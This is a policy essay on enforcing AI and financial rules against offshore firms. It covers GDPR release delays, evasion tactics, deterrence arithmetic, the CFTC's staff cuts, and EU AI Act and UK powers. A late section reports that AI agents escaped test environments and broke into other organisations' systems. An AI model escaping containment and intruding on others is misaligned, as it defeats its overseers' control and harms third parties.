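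Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the same four companies faced similar data laws in both markets. Yet they held back about 15 more releases in the market where regulators enforced the law harder, a gap of 11% to 7%. On its face, this is evidence that companies respond to enforcement as well as to the text of a law.

GovAI gives two likely reasons for the gap: European regulators enforced more aggressively, and they were slower to explain how the law applied to language models. Its summary doesn't separate the two, but the policy advice depends on which matters more. If companies mainly feared penalties, tougher enforcement would delay products. If they were mainly waiting for answers, regulators could shorten the wait by publishing guidance sooner, without giving up any protection.

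Meta's plan to train its AI on users' public posts shows how the two reasons can work together. Meta paused the plan in both the EU and Britain in June 2024, after regulators objected. It resumed in Britain that September, with the ICO monitoring it but giving no formal approval. In the EU, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion. The board gave one in December, and Meta resumed only in spring 2025. Neither regulator had fined Meta over the plan, so the extra months in the EU look like a wait for guidance. But Ireland had fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over data transfers, which gave it good reason not to guess what the law required.

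A company waits for guidance only when the law is unclear and guessing wrong would be expensive. The absence of delays in early 2026 supports this, since European regulators had clarified much of the law by then but were still imposing large fines. GovAI also suggests that the companies had become better at compliance and keener to sell everywhere, which would produce the same trend.

John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, says in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and implement AI rules. They should, but a delay can also improve the product. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the UK in March 2023 and in the EU only that July, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Google used part of those four months to add clearer explanations and more controls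 for users.

The study covers only four large American developers. Nudification sites and Chinese publishers of open weights have less to lose in Europe and may behave differently.

### Telling compliance from evasion

A firm complies if it stops breaching the rule and the people the rule protects are better off as a result. It evades the rule if it keeps breaching it and hides the breach. Avoidance falls between the two, because the firm obeys the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. The distinction matters because an authority can punish evasion under existing law but usually needs a better-drafted rule to stop avoidance.

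| Response | Usual verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoblocking | Compliance | Local cards still work, or staff help users get round the block |
| Delay | Compliance | The product arrives late and unchanged |
| Withdrawal | Compliance | The service returns under another name or through a reseller |
| Shell company | Avoidance, or evasion if the firm lies about control | The managers really have moved |
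| Restructuring outside a definition | Avoidance | The change removes the danger as well as the label |
| Releasing weights instead of a service | Depends on the statute | The publisher still earns money from local use |

### Geoblocking, delay and withdrawal

Regulators generally accept a geoblock, as Ofcom did when Undress.cc left the UK. An investigator can test one by trying to buy a subscription with a domestic bank card while connected through a VPN. If the payment goes through, the provider either hasn't checked the card's country or ignores it. The regulator could then demand payment records to find out how many such customers the provider has. Identity checks would be stronger evidence, as they were for crypto exchanges, but they would be a heavy burden for a free chatbot and would make it collect more personal data.

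A delay is harder to judge from outside, because a company fixing a product and a company waiting for political pressure to build both look inactive. The regulator can ask the company what has to change before launch and when each change will be ready. Bard's delay would pass this test, but a company that can't name a single change is probably using its delay to bargain.

Threats to withdraw deserve some scepticism. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI still sells there. A threat is more believable when the company earns little in the market or when compliance would mean rebuilding its product. If a firm does leave, the authority should check whether the same interface, payment account or model has reappeared under a new name before closing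 the case.

### Shell companies and new contracts

There is little public evidence of AI providers using shell companies to escape regulation. The clearest AI example involves customers rather than providers. In September 2025 Anthropic said that some firms from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China, had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. It barred companies more than half owned by such firms, wherever the companies were incorporated. An ownership test like this is easy to write, but a determined buyer can evade it by having someone else hold the shares.

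Even when the CFTC loosened its swaps rules in 2020, it kept the test based on a company's principal place of business, because it expected that some firms would otherwise reincorporate abroad. A company can escape that test by moving its managers abroad, but that costs much more than registering a shell company there.

The CFTC also adds together the swap dealing of companies under common control when deciding whether they must register. Otherwise, a group could stay below any threshold by splitting itself up. Berkovitz saw this weakness in the test for significant risk subsidiaries, which applies to each subsidiary separately, so a bank nearing the limit could open another subsidiary. An AI law that applies above a certain number of users or amount of revenue would have the same weakness unless the threshold covered the whole group.

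A large company may not need to create a new entity. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, so that European law would no longer cover them. The move closely resembles Goldman's letter to its clients. It was lawful and, because these users lived outside Europe, it arguably left the people the EU most wanted to protect no worse off. Moving the contracts of users in France would not have avoided the GDPR, which applies to services offered to people in the EU.

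### Falling outside a definition

Any rule that covers a category gives firms a reason to leave that category. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes a 2001 Chrysler that the company designed to count as a light truck to avoid the stricter environmental rules for passenger cars. The researchers predict similar behaviour under the AI Act but acknowledge that they found little documentation of it in practice because the law is so new.

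One predicted tactic is the "human veneer". The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a company might put a person between the system and the final decision and argue that the system only gives advice. The argument looks weak, because the same definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system. A regulator could also check how often the reviewers disagree with the system and how long they spend on each case. If they approve 998 of 1,000 recommendations in a few seconds each, their review changes very little.

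Thresholds based on the computing power used in training encourage a similar response. According to research that Ansari reviews, a developer can stay below a threshold by building on an existing model or by letting a model compute for longer on each answer. Many developers do both for ordinary engineering reasons, so a regulator can't infer a motive from the design. It can avoid the question of motive by testing what the finished model can do and basing the duty on the result.

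### Weights instead of a service

A developer can also stop offering a hosted service in a country and publish the model's weights instead. That removes most of the connections to the country that nexus tests depend on. Legislators have sometimes encouraged this, as in the AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some of its duties to promote research and innovation. A developer that uses the exemption as intended is complying with the Act.

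There is no public case of a developer releasing weights mainly to escape a regulator. Developers have other good reasons to release them, such as winning users and weakening rivals. Meta has excluded the EU from some of its Llama licences, which suggests that large companies don't see releasing weights as a safe way round European law.

Whatever the developer's motive, publishing a model's weights can leave the public less protected than a regulated service would. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that people can run released weights without guardrails, and that Europe has little influence over the American and Chinese laboratories that produce most open-weight models. If a regulator's demands lead a developer to replace a monitored chatbot with downloadable weights, even successful enforcement may increase the risk of misuse.

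A regulator can judge whether a developer has really left the market by looking for income it still earns there. A developer that publishes its model's weights and then charges local cloud companies for support or a share of revenue is still doing business in the country. If it earns nothing there, the regulator can reach only the local companies that host the model or build on it.

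## What enforcement money buys

A larger budget lets an authority investigate more breaches, but firms change their behaviour only if breaking the law costs them more than obeying it. For a firm that cares only about money, the authority deters a breach when

*p*(*cF* + *L*) > *G*.

All the terms cover the same period, such as a year:

- *p* is the chance that the authority takes successful action against the firm.
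- *c* is the share of the fine that the authority manages to collect.
- *F* is the fine.
- *L* is what the firm loses if the authority cuts it off from the market, for example by having its site blocked or its card payments stopped.
- *G* is what the firm gains from the breach, compared with obeying the law.

The earlier compliance formula used *L* for every loss an order could cause. This one separates the fine from the lost business because an authority needs different tools for each.

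Suppose a foreign AI provider gains $2 million from a breach that carries a $10 million fine. The authority has a 5% chance of acting, would collect only a fifth of the fine, and can't cut the provider off. The provider's expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $100,000, a twentieth of its gain.

| Change | *p* | *cF* | *L* | Expected cost | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | $2 million | 0 | $100,000 | No |
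| Double the fine | 0.05 | $4 million | 0 | $200,000 | No |
| Raise the chance of action instead | 0.2 | $2 million | 0 | $400,000 | No |
| Add a power to cut the firm off | 0.05 | $2 million | $9 million | $550,000 | No |
| Raise the chance of action and add the power | 0.2 | $2 million | $9 million | $2.2 million | Yes |

Bringing four times as many cases does more to deter the firm than doubling the fine, but the breach would still be profitable. In this example, more cases alone could never be enough, because even if the authority were certain to act, the firm would lose $2 million, exactly what it gained. At the original odds, the fine would have to be more than $200 million to deter the firm.

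Money mainly raises *p*, by paying for people who find breaches and build cases. Tracing assets can raise *c* a little, but it doesn't help when a foreign court won't enforce another country's penalties. *L* depends on the authority's legal powers and on how much lawful business the firm has to lose. Blocking a nudification site that sells nothing lawful stops the breach, but the owner loses only unlawful income, so he is no worse off than if he had obeyed the law from the start.

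Firms also have to guess *p*, probably partly by watching what happens to other firms. One well-publicised case can therefore affect their guesses far out of proportion to its share of the year's cases.

### Insider trading laws with and without prosecutions

The best-known evidence for this comes from insider trading, which is buying or selling shares using confidential information. Investors who expect insiders to cheat them pay less for shares, so companies must offer them a higher return. Economists call that return the cost of equity.

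*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) studied all 103 countries that had stock markets. Insider trading was illegal in 87 of them, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. After controlling for other variables, the study found that a country's cost of equity did not change when the country banned insider trading, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

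This is striking support for spending on enforcement, but a first prosecution rarely happens in isolation. The government may also be improving its courts and accounting rules, and investors may be responding to all of these changes. The cost of equity also reflects what investors believe about insider trading, which may differ from how much of it occurs.

Bhattacharya and Daouk later reached a stronger conclusion. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (2009) found that the cost of equity rose when an emerging market banned insider trading but did not enforce the ban. It found no such effect in developed countries. The analysis allowed for the possibility that changes in the cost of equity lead countries to pass or enforce laws, as well as the reverse.

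Their explanation requires two conditions. The law must solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all obeyed but each person does better by cheating, and some people must obey the law even when nobody enforces it. In insider trading without a ban, many insiders trade on rough information and compete away most of each other's profits. An unenforced ban stops only the insiders who obey it voluntarily. The rest face less competition, so they have more to gain from getting better information, and they take more from ordinary investors than all the insiders together did before.

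Safety testing of AI models could meet both conditions. Suppose two developers each earn $3 million if both test their models thoroughly, and $1 million each if neither does, because accidents put customers off. If only one tests, the other reaches the market first and earns $4 million, while the one that tests loses $1 million. With no law, both skip the tests and earn $1 million each. With an enforced law, both test and earn $3 million each. If the law exists but nobody enforces it, a developer that obeys on principle while its rival skips the tests ends up $2 million worse off than with no law. A domestic company with a cautious legal department could easily be in that position against an offshore rival.

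Bhattacharya and Daouk say that the argument doesn't extend to pollution, because polluting does not protect a factory from other polluters. Making fake nude images doesn't protect the maker from other people's fakes either, so an unenforced ban on nudification apps would probably be useless but not harmful in this way.

### Do regulators' budgets matter?

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006) compared securities laws across countries and concluded that disclosure rules and private lawsuits helped stock markets grow, but public enforcement had little effect. The World Bank adopted a similar view in its advice to governments.

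Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, measured each securities regulator's staff relative to the country's population, and its budget relative to the size of the economy. They thought the earlier work was wrong to score regulators on their formal powers, because a regulator can have powers without the staff to use them. Countries with better-resourced regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more companies going public. Resources explained these differences about as well as disclosure rules did, and better than rules on private liability.

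Jackson and Roe think that cause and effect probably run both ways, since a country with many shareholders may vote for a bigger regulator. Their results also weakened when they adjusted for a few countries with a large influence on the averages. And they couldn't tell which of a regulator's activities mattered, because the same budget pays for watching markets, investigating firms, bringing cases and writing better rules. An adviser therefore can't use the study to show that money for prosecutions works better than money for writing rules.

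In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jackson and Jeffery Zhang write that later research with better data has settled the direction of causation, and that enforcement does affect markets. Jackson is defending his own earlier position, but he and Zhang acknowledge that studies of crypto enforcement offer no clear lesson for policy. A token's price could fall after a lawsuit because the regulator destroyed something valuable, or because buyers now see what they would have lost.

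Studying one regulator over time avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. In *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014) tracked the SEC's budget and caseload from shortly after the Second World War until 2010. When the SEC's resources grew, it opened more investigations but brought fewer enforcement cases. They conclude that firms were complying better.

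Case counts are hard to interpret because an agency may bring fewer cases when firms are obeying the law or when nobody is checking. The number of investigations helps distinguish the two, since an agency that investigates more and finds less to prosecute is probably succeeding.

These studies all concern stock markets, where most defendants live or do business within the regulator's reach. They are good evidence that an unenforced law achieves little, but weaker evidence on whether extra money works when the defendant is in the Seychelles.

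### The CFTC loses a fifth of its staff

The CFTC has recently provided a test in reverse. The main statute it enforces stayed much the same in 2025 while the agency shrank.

The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) reports that the agency's staff fell 21.5% in a year, from the equivalent of about 708 full-time employees at the end of September 2024 to 556. Federal personnel data cited in Bloomberg Government's *CFTC's Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets* show a slower decline, from 726 to 631 over the same year and then to 551 by March 2026.

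Enforcement lost slightly more than the rest of the agency. *Reed Presses CFTC Chair on Lack of Enforcement Action*, from Senator Reed's office, reports that between 2024 and spring 2026 the Enforcement Division shrank from 140 people to 105 and its budget from $64 million to $47 million. In a letter published by Senator Durbin's office (2026), five senators cited reports that the Chicago office had gone from 20 enforcement lawyers to none, but qualified them with "if accurate" and asked the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, for the real figures. Chicago lawyers had led some of the agency's most significant cases.

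The number of new cases fell much faster than the number of staff. The senators' letter lists 96 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2023, 58 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Other counts differ but are also consistent with a steep fall. Banking Dive reported that Reuters had found 11 actions in the year to January 2026, and Senator Reed found only one new action on the CFTC's website for all of 2025. The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2025 includes the last months of the Biden administration.

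### Fewer lawyers or different priorities?

The staff cuts could explain roughly a third of the fall. In 2024 the Enforcement Division brought 58 actions with 140 people. At the same rate, 105 people would have brought about 43, or 15 fewer. The agency actually brought 13, which is 45 fewer.

This probably overstates the direct effect of the cuts, since the division didn't drop to 105 people at the start of the year. But it could understate the effect, because a case can end when the one lawyer who knows it leaves. Still, something other than headcount must explain much of the fall.

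The agency's leaders had said openly that they wanted different cases. Caroline Pham, who became acting chair in January 2025, announced that by May the division had disposed of half of its open matters, several hundred in all, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. In April she told staff not to charge crypto firms with regulatory violations, such as failing to register, unless the firms knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. Lawyers at Akin (2026) concluded that the decline in enforcement "was by design".

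Pham said that closing compliance cases would free staff to catch fraudsters. If that had happened quickly, new fraud cases should have gone up. But Paul, Weiss found that all the crypto fraud actions the agency pursued in 2025 had begun before that year.

Lawyers at Foley & Lardner considered another explanation, that the CFTC could hardly start new cases in mid-2025 because it had only two of its five commissioners. They pointed out that it brought many cases in late 2021 and early 2022, when it also had two.

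Some of the damage does look like lost capacity. Joe Konizeski, a CFTC enforcement lawyer for 26 years until he was forced out in 2025, told NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) that a lack of staff made the agency drop a case against WorldWideMarkets, a currency firm accused of defrauding users of millions. Yet fraud against ordinary customers was exactly what the new leadership said it wanted to pursue. The agency also attended 57 meetings and task forces with other enforcement authorities in fiscal 2025, down from 106 the year before. Some of those authorities are foreign, and cases against offshore firms depend on them.

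The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the change in priorities drove people out. Another former CFTC lawyer, Jeff Le Rich, told NPR that the agency punished staff for bringing crypto cases. A third said people left once it became clear that enforcement no longer mattered. These accounts come from unhappy former employees, and the CFTC did not directly address Le Rich's claim. But if they are right, a future chair who wants to restore the old priorities will first have to replace the people who knew how to carry them out.

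The CFTC's staff fell by a fifth while its unspent appropriations grew by about $16 million, so budget cuts did not cause the decline. The agency's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records an appropriation of $365 million for that year, and Congress gave it the same amount for 2026. A legislature that funds enforcement can't assume that the agency will use the money to hire investigators.

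The CFTC is now seeking an increase to $410 million and 650 posts for fiscal 2027, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). Senator Reed points out that only $6 million of the increase and three of the new posts are for enforcement. The agency told NPR in October that it was on track to hire about 100 people by the end of 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, planned to start in December an inquiry into the staff cuts.

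Selig, who replaced Pham in December 2025, has kept her approach. His enforcement director, David Miller, said in March 2026 that "the era of regulation by enforcement is over". Miller listed his priorities as insider trading, market manipulation, disruptive trading, retail fraud and wilful breaches of money-laundering and identity-check rules (Yatter, Young and Federico (2026), in *New CFTC Enforcement Director Speaks on Priorities, Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*). The list would still cover much of what Binance did. But the agency's financial report criticises the use of "Depression-era laws of questionable modern applicability", and the statute that the CFTC used against offshore crypto exchanges dates from 1936. Relying on old law therefore has a political weakness even when the law fits, because officials who dislike the result can stop applying it.

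The collapse in cases doesn't show how much misconduct has increased. Nobody publishes a count of undetected breaches, and a firm that began cheating in 2025 might not be caught for years. Even at full strength, the agency took almost six years to sue BitMEX.

### Why the sums of money mislead

Agencies like to report how much money they won, and their critics use the same figures. The senators' letter contrasts the CFTC's $17.1 billion in fiscal 2024 with less than $10 million in 2025. These totals are a poor measure of effectiveness, since the CFTC can't have become over 1,700 times less effective in a year.

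The FTX judgment makes up most of the total for 2024. Only $2.6 billion of that total was penalties, according to the CFTC, and the rest was restitution and surrendered gains.

The figure for 2025 depends on which cases are counted. Reuters reported $1 billion for the year to January 2026, about a hundred times the senators' figure for a period that mostly overlaps. The lower figure probably covers only new cases, while the higher one includes judgments in old ones. The largest judgment Paul, Weiss lists was for about $452 million, against five foreign companies and three foreign citizens who had run a fraud in binary options, which are bets on whether a price will rise or fall. The CFTC had sued them in 2019. Another judgment, for about $129 million, came from a case it filed in 2022. Totals that include such judgments reflect work the agency's staff did several years earlier.

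Both of those were default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't contest the case. A foreign defendant who ignores the lawsuit may well ignore the penalty too. At the end of September 2025 the CFTC was owed $3.25 billion in penalties, fines and fees, and it expected to collect less than half of 1% of that. That percentage understates the share of all fines it collects, because firms that pay promptly drop off the list while the worst debts stay on it for years. The agency collected $911 million during the same year, apparently nearly all of it from amounts it was already owed when the year began.

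The SEC has started to publish a more realistic version of its enforcement total. The SEC (2026) reported orders worth $17.9 billion for fiscal 2025, including old judgments over an $8 billion fraud and sums it treated as already satisfied by orders in other cases. Excluding these leaves about $2.7 billion, or 15% of the headline figure, according to Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026).

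A better measure of enforcement against offshore AI providers would be how many of the services an authority pursued have stopped the breach, and how long it took. Ofcom has done much better by that measure than you would expect from its unpaid fines. An authority should also publish the number of investigations it opens, so that outsiders can tell better compliance from neglect by the authority.

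### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

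The total of 140 overstates the Office's enforcement capacity, because the Office also promotes AI research and helps companies adopt AI. The safety unit's headcount is a better measure, and it is well under half that of the CFTC's Enforcement Division even after the division's cuts. The unit's staff must also evaluate models and follow the research, so they can spend only part of their time building cases. The unit can get some technical help from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

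On the other hand, the Office has far fewer firms to watch, because the AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to a small number of large developers, many of which want to keep selling in Europe. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to compel them to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. With these powers, forty specialists overseeing a dozen cooperative companies may achieve more than a hundred lawyers pursuing anonymous websites.

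A mostly technical staff makes sense for finding breaches, but it is unclear whether the Office could sustain a long court case against a developer with a large legal budget. The GDPR was under-enforced against large technology companies for years, and the same could happen here.

### What ten offshore cases a year would cost

No authority publishes the average cost of a case against an offshore AI provider, so any estimate must rest on assumptions. Suppose a government wants a team that can open ten such cases a year and take each one to a final order.

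| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a case | 2 years | BitMEX took 25 months from the first news of an investigation to the civil order; Undress.cc took eight months |
| Staff on each open case | 2 full-time | Judgment: one lawyer, half an investigator's time and half an engineer's |
| Shared staff | 10 | Judgment: four to look for breaches, three to work with foreign authorities, three to manage |
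| Annual cost per post | $450,000 | The CFTC Enforcement Division's $47 million divided by its 105 people |
| Foreign lawyers and private investigators | $250,000 per case | Judgment |
| Computing, test purchases and model testing | $1 million a year | Judgment |

The team opens ten cases a year and each takes two years, so 20 are open at any time. Those cases need 40 people, and shared staff bring the total to 50. The 50 posts cost $22.5 million a year. Outside help adds $2.5 million and testing adds $1 million, for a total of $26 million a year, or $2.6 million per case.

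The staffing assumption is plausible given the CFTC's record. In 2024 the agency used about 2.4 years of enforcement staff time for each new action, and this estimate allows five. Offshore cases should take more work than average because staff have to find out who owns the company, serve papers abroad and deal with foreign officials, but the assumption that they take about twice as much is a guess.

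Some of the assumptions matter much more than others:

| Change to the estimate | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $26 million |
| Posts cost $361,000, the average across the Federal Trade Commission | 50 | $21.5 million |
| Posts cost $631,000, the average across the CFTC | 50 | $35 million |
| Each case needs only one person | 30 | $17 million |
| Cases last four years | 90 | $44 million |

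The two agency-wide averages come from budget requests for fiscal 2027. The FTC (2026) requested $426.7 million for 1,183 posts, and the CFTC requested $410 million for 650. The averages include rent, computers and other shared costs that a division's own budget may leave out. They also reflect American costs, and many other governments pay their lawyers much less.

The largest risk is that cases run long. Clearview AI has been fighting its British fine since 2022, and a few opponents like that would occupy much of the team. Software might reduce the number of people each case needs. Selig told Congress that automation and AI had made the CFTC more efficient, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Requests Budget Increase, Defends Enforcement Record*, but the agency brought only 13 cases in a year, so its record does not yet offer much support for the claim.

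On the same assumptions, the AI Office's safety unit could open seven or eight cases a year if its 40 people did nothing else.

How much deterrence $26 million buys depends on how many firms are breaking the law. If 200 offshore providers are in breach, ten cases a year give each a 5% chance of facing one, which is the starting point of the worked example. Raising that chance to 20% would take 40 cases a year and about $100 million, if costs grow in proportion. If the authority is concerned with only 50 providers, the original team's ten cases already give each a 20% chance. If it is concerned with only ten large developers, it could open a case against each of them every year. The same budget therefore buys far more deterrence against a few large firms than against hundreds of small apps, and large firms also have more to lose.

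Small apps are expensive to pursue one at a time. At these prices, two people working for eight months on a case like Undress.cc would cost about $600,000, around eight times the £55,000 its owner paid, so an authority can't expect to finance such work from fines. It can reduce the cost by jointly investigating the companies behind several sites, since one owner, payment account or piece of software often serves many sites.

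## Choosing between a prohibition, enforcement money and enforcement powers

An authority usually needs a new statute before it can read a laboratory's test results or make a payment firm drop a customer, even if it hires more investigators. An adviser therefore has to compare three options, which are a new prohibition, more enforcement money and new enforcement powers. The prohibition and the powers take legislative time.

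| Option | What it changes | Example | When it achieves little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Lawful conduct becomes unlawful | The EU's ban on nudification apps | The conduct was already unlawful, or nobody can act on a breach |
| Enforcement money | The authority finds more breaches and brings more cases | A larger AI Office | The law has a gap, or the provider has nothing to lose |
| Enforcement power | The authority can demand information or cut a provider off | Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act | The authority lacks the staff to use it |

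Statutes often create enforcement powers by imposing duties, so these powers can look like prohibitions. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a breach would itself hurt anybody. Publishing a fake nude hurts the person depicted, while failing to give a regulator a contact address only makes every other rule harder to enforce. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 added enforcement powers rather than a ban on any new kind of fraud. It made the existing ban usable across borders, partly by letting the FTC share evidence with foreign agencies.

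### The AI Act's powers over foreign developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that in the intervening year, the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face "from a corporate blog". Many developers did sign a voluntary Code of Practice that year, but they knew that enforcement was coming.

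Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must check that the developer has written its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. The representative must resign and tell the Office why if it has reason to think the developer is breaking its duties. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

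The representative required by Article 54 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office somebody to contact and a set of documents within reach of European courts. But the Act doesn't make the representative pay the developer's penalties, and a company that wants nothing from Europe can ignore the duty to appoint one, as Clearview AI did with the equivalent duty in the GDPR. Even then Article 54 is useful, because an official can prove in an afternoon that a developer has no representative, whereas proving that it tested a model badly could take years.

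Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three further powers, which the Office can use in sequence:

- Under Article 91, it can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including the source code.
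- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Article 101 applies the same maximum to developers that ignore a request or refuse access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for these breaches. The difference matters because a developer with something to hide might choose to pay the smaller fine rather than disclose its files.

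Orders under Article 93 bind the developer, but the article includes no power to make a cloud company or a download site stop carrying the model. It therefore works well against a foreign developer only if that developer has European revenue.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, suggests that enforcement may take years. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, two years later. Cases can end much sooner when a company offers binding commitments. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that paid users to watch videos, and the Commission made that commitment binding 105 days after opening the case.

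The Commission sent its first requests under the AI Act on 1 September 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. This was a sensible start for a small office, because letters take little work and failing to answer one is a breach that is easy to prove. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code of Practice, such as Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed ones.

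### Does the research exemption protect escaped agents?

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

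The Commission has at least two replies. The first is that the same paragraph does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on the open internet. But an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing poorly, because the definition requires a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended to try out its agents on Hugging Face.

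The better reply is that at least one of the models involved had already been released. The Next Web reported that OpenAI confirmed the models included Sol, its flagship at the time. If Europeans could already use Sol in July, it had reached the market, so the exemption would be hard to apply to it. OpenAI could answer that an unreleased research model played the broadest confirmed role.

An investigation would help either way, because the Commission needs the companies' records to establish which model did what. But the Commission shouldn't rely on the courts to settle the law quickly. Clearview's British case has lasted more than four years, while the EU's latest amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. If governments want the Act to cover dangerous testing, amending Article 2(8) could be faster than litigating over it.

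### Who can enforce the nudification ban?

The Digital Omnibus also added an outright prohibition to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned nudification apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the deal the Parliament and member states reached in May, the ban also covers general image tools supplied without reasonable safeguards against such use.

Criminal laws on intimate images leave a gap for toolmakers. The ban fills it by making supply of the tool unlawful in itself, so a regulator no longer has to find a victim, prove the supplier's intent or rely on data protection law.

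The fines are much less useful. The Act's maximum for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000. If the authority collected 2% of that, the share Ofcom has collected of the fines on its mostly foreign defendants, the site would pay €1,400.

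National market surveillance authorities, which normally check the safety of products such as toys and machinery, do most of the enforcement. Several member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. The AI Office also handles some enforcement. In May, Christoph described the Omnibus as giving the Office sole supervision of systems built on their provider's own model and of AI inside very large platforms. The Office would therefore supervise a chatbot like Grok, while a national authority would deal with an anonymous website.

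An authority's best tool against a site with no assets in Europe is the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, the authority can order the removal of online content about an illegal product. If the site refuses, the authority can have internet companies restrict access to it. The AI Act applies these rules to AI systems, so banning nudification apps also makes it possible to block them. That may be the ban's most important effect on offshore sites, but it depends on authorities having staff who know how to use this power.

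### Britain's AI clause

Britain has no comparable statute for advanced models. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests models before release, but only with the developers' consent. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, that the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government to keep that access. An authority with a legal right to examine the models would depend less on such negotiations.

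Narayan also said the government was considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for services such as energy, health and drinking water. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation.

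The clause could reach far beyond Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) explains that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refused. The bill could also cover open-weight models. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill already applies to companies that provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established.

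Smith objects that ministers introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it. That criticism seems fair, especially as the important details will come in regulations, which Parliament cannot normally amend. She also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding security flaws, and that regulation may delay access to them. This is a good reason to use the power carefully but a weaker reason to do without it, because the more hospitals and electricity companies depend on foreign models, the more the government needs to know about how those models fail.

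An earlier addition to the bill may work better against a developer that refuses to cooperate. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers asked in August for the power to order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable what they had already installed. The order would bind a British company, so it wouldn't matter whether the supplier had British assets. But ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, which would make a mistaken order hard to challenge.

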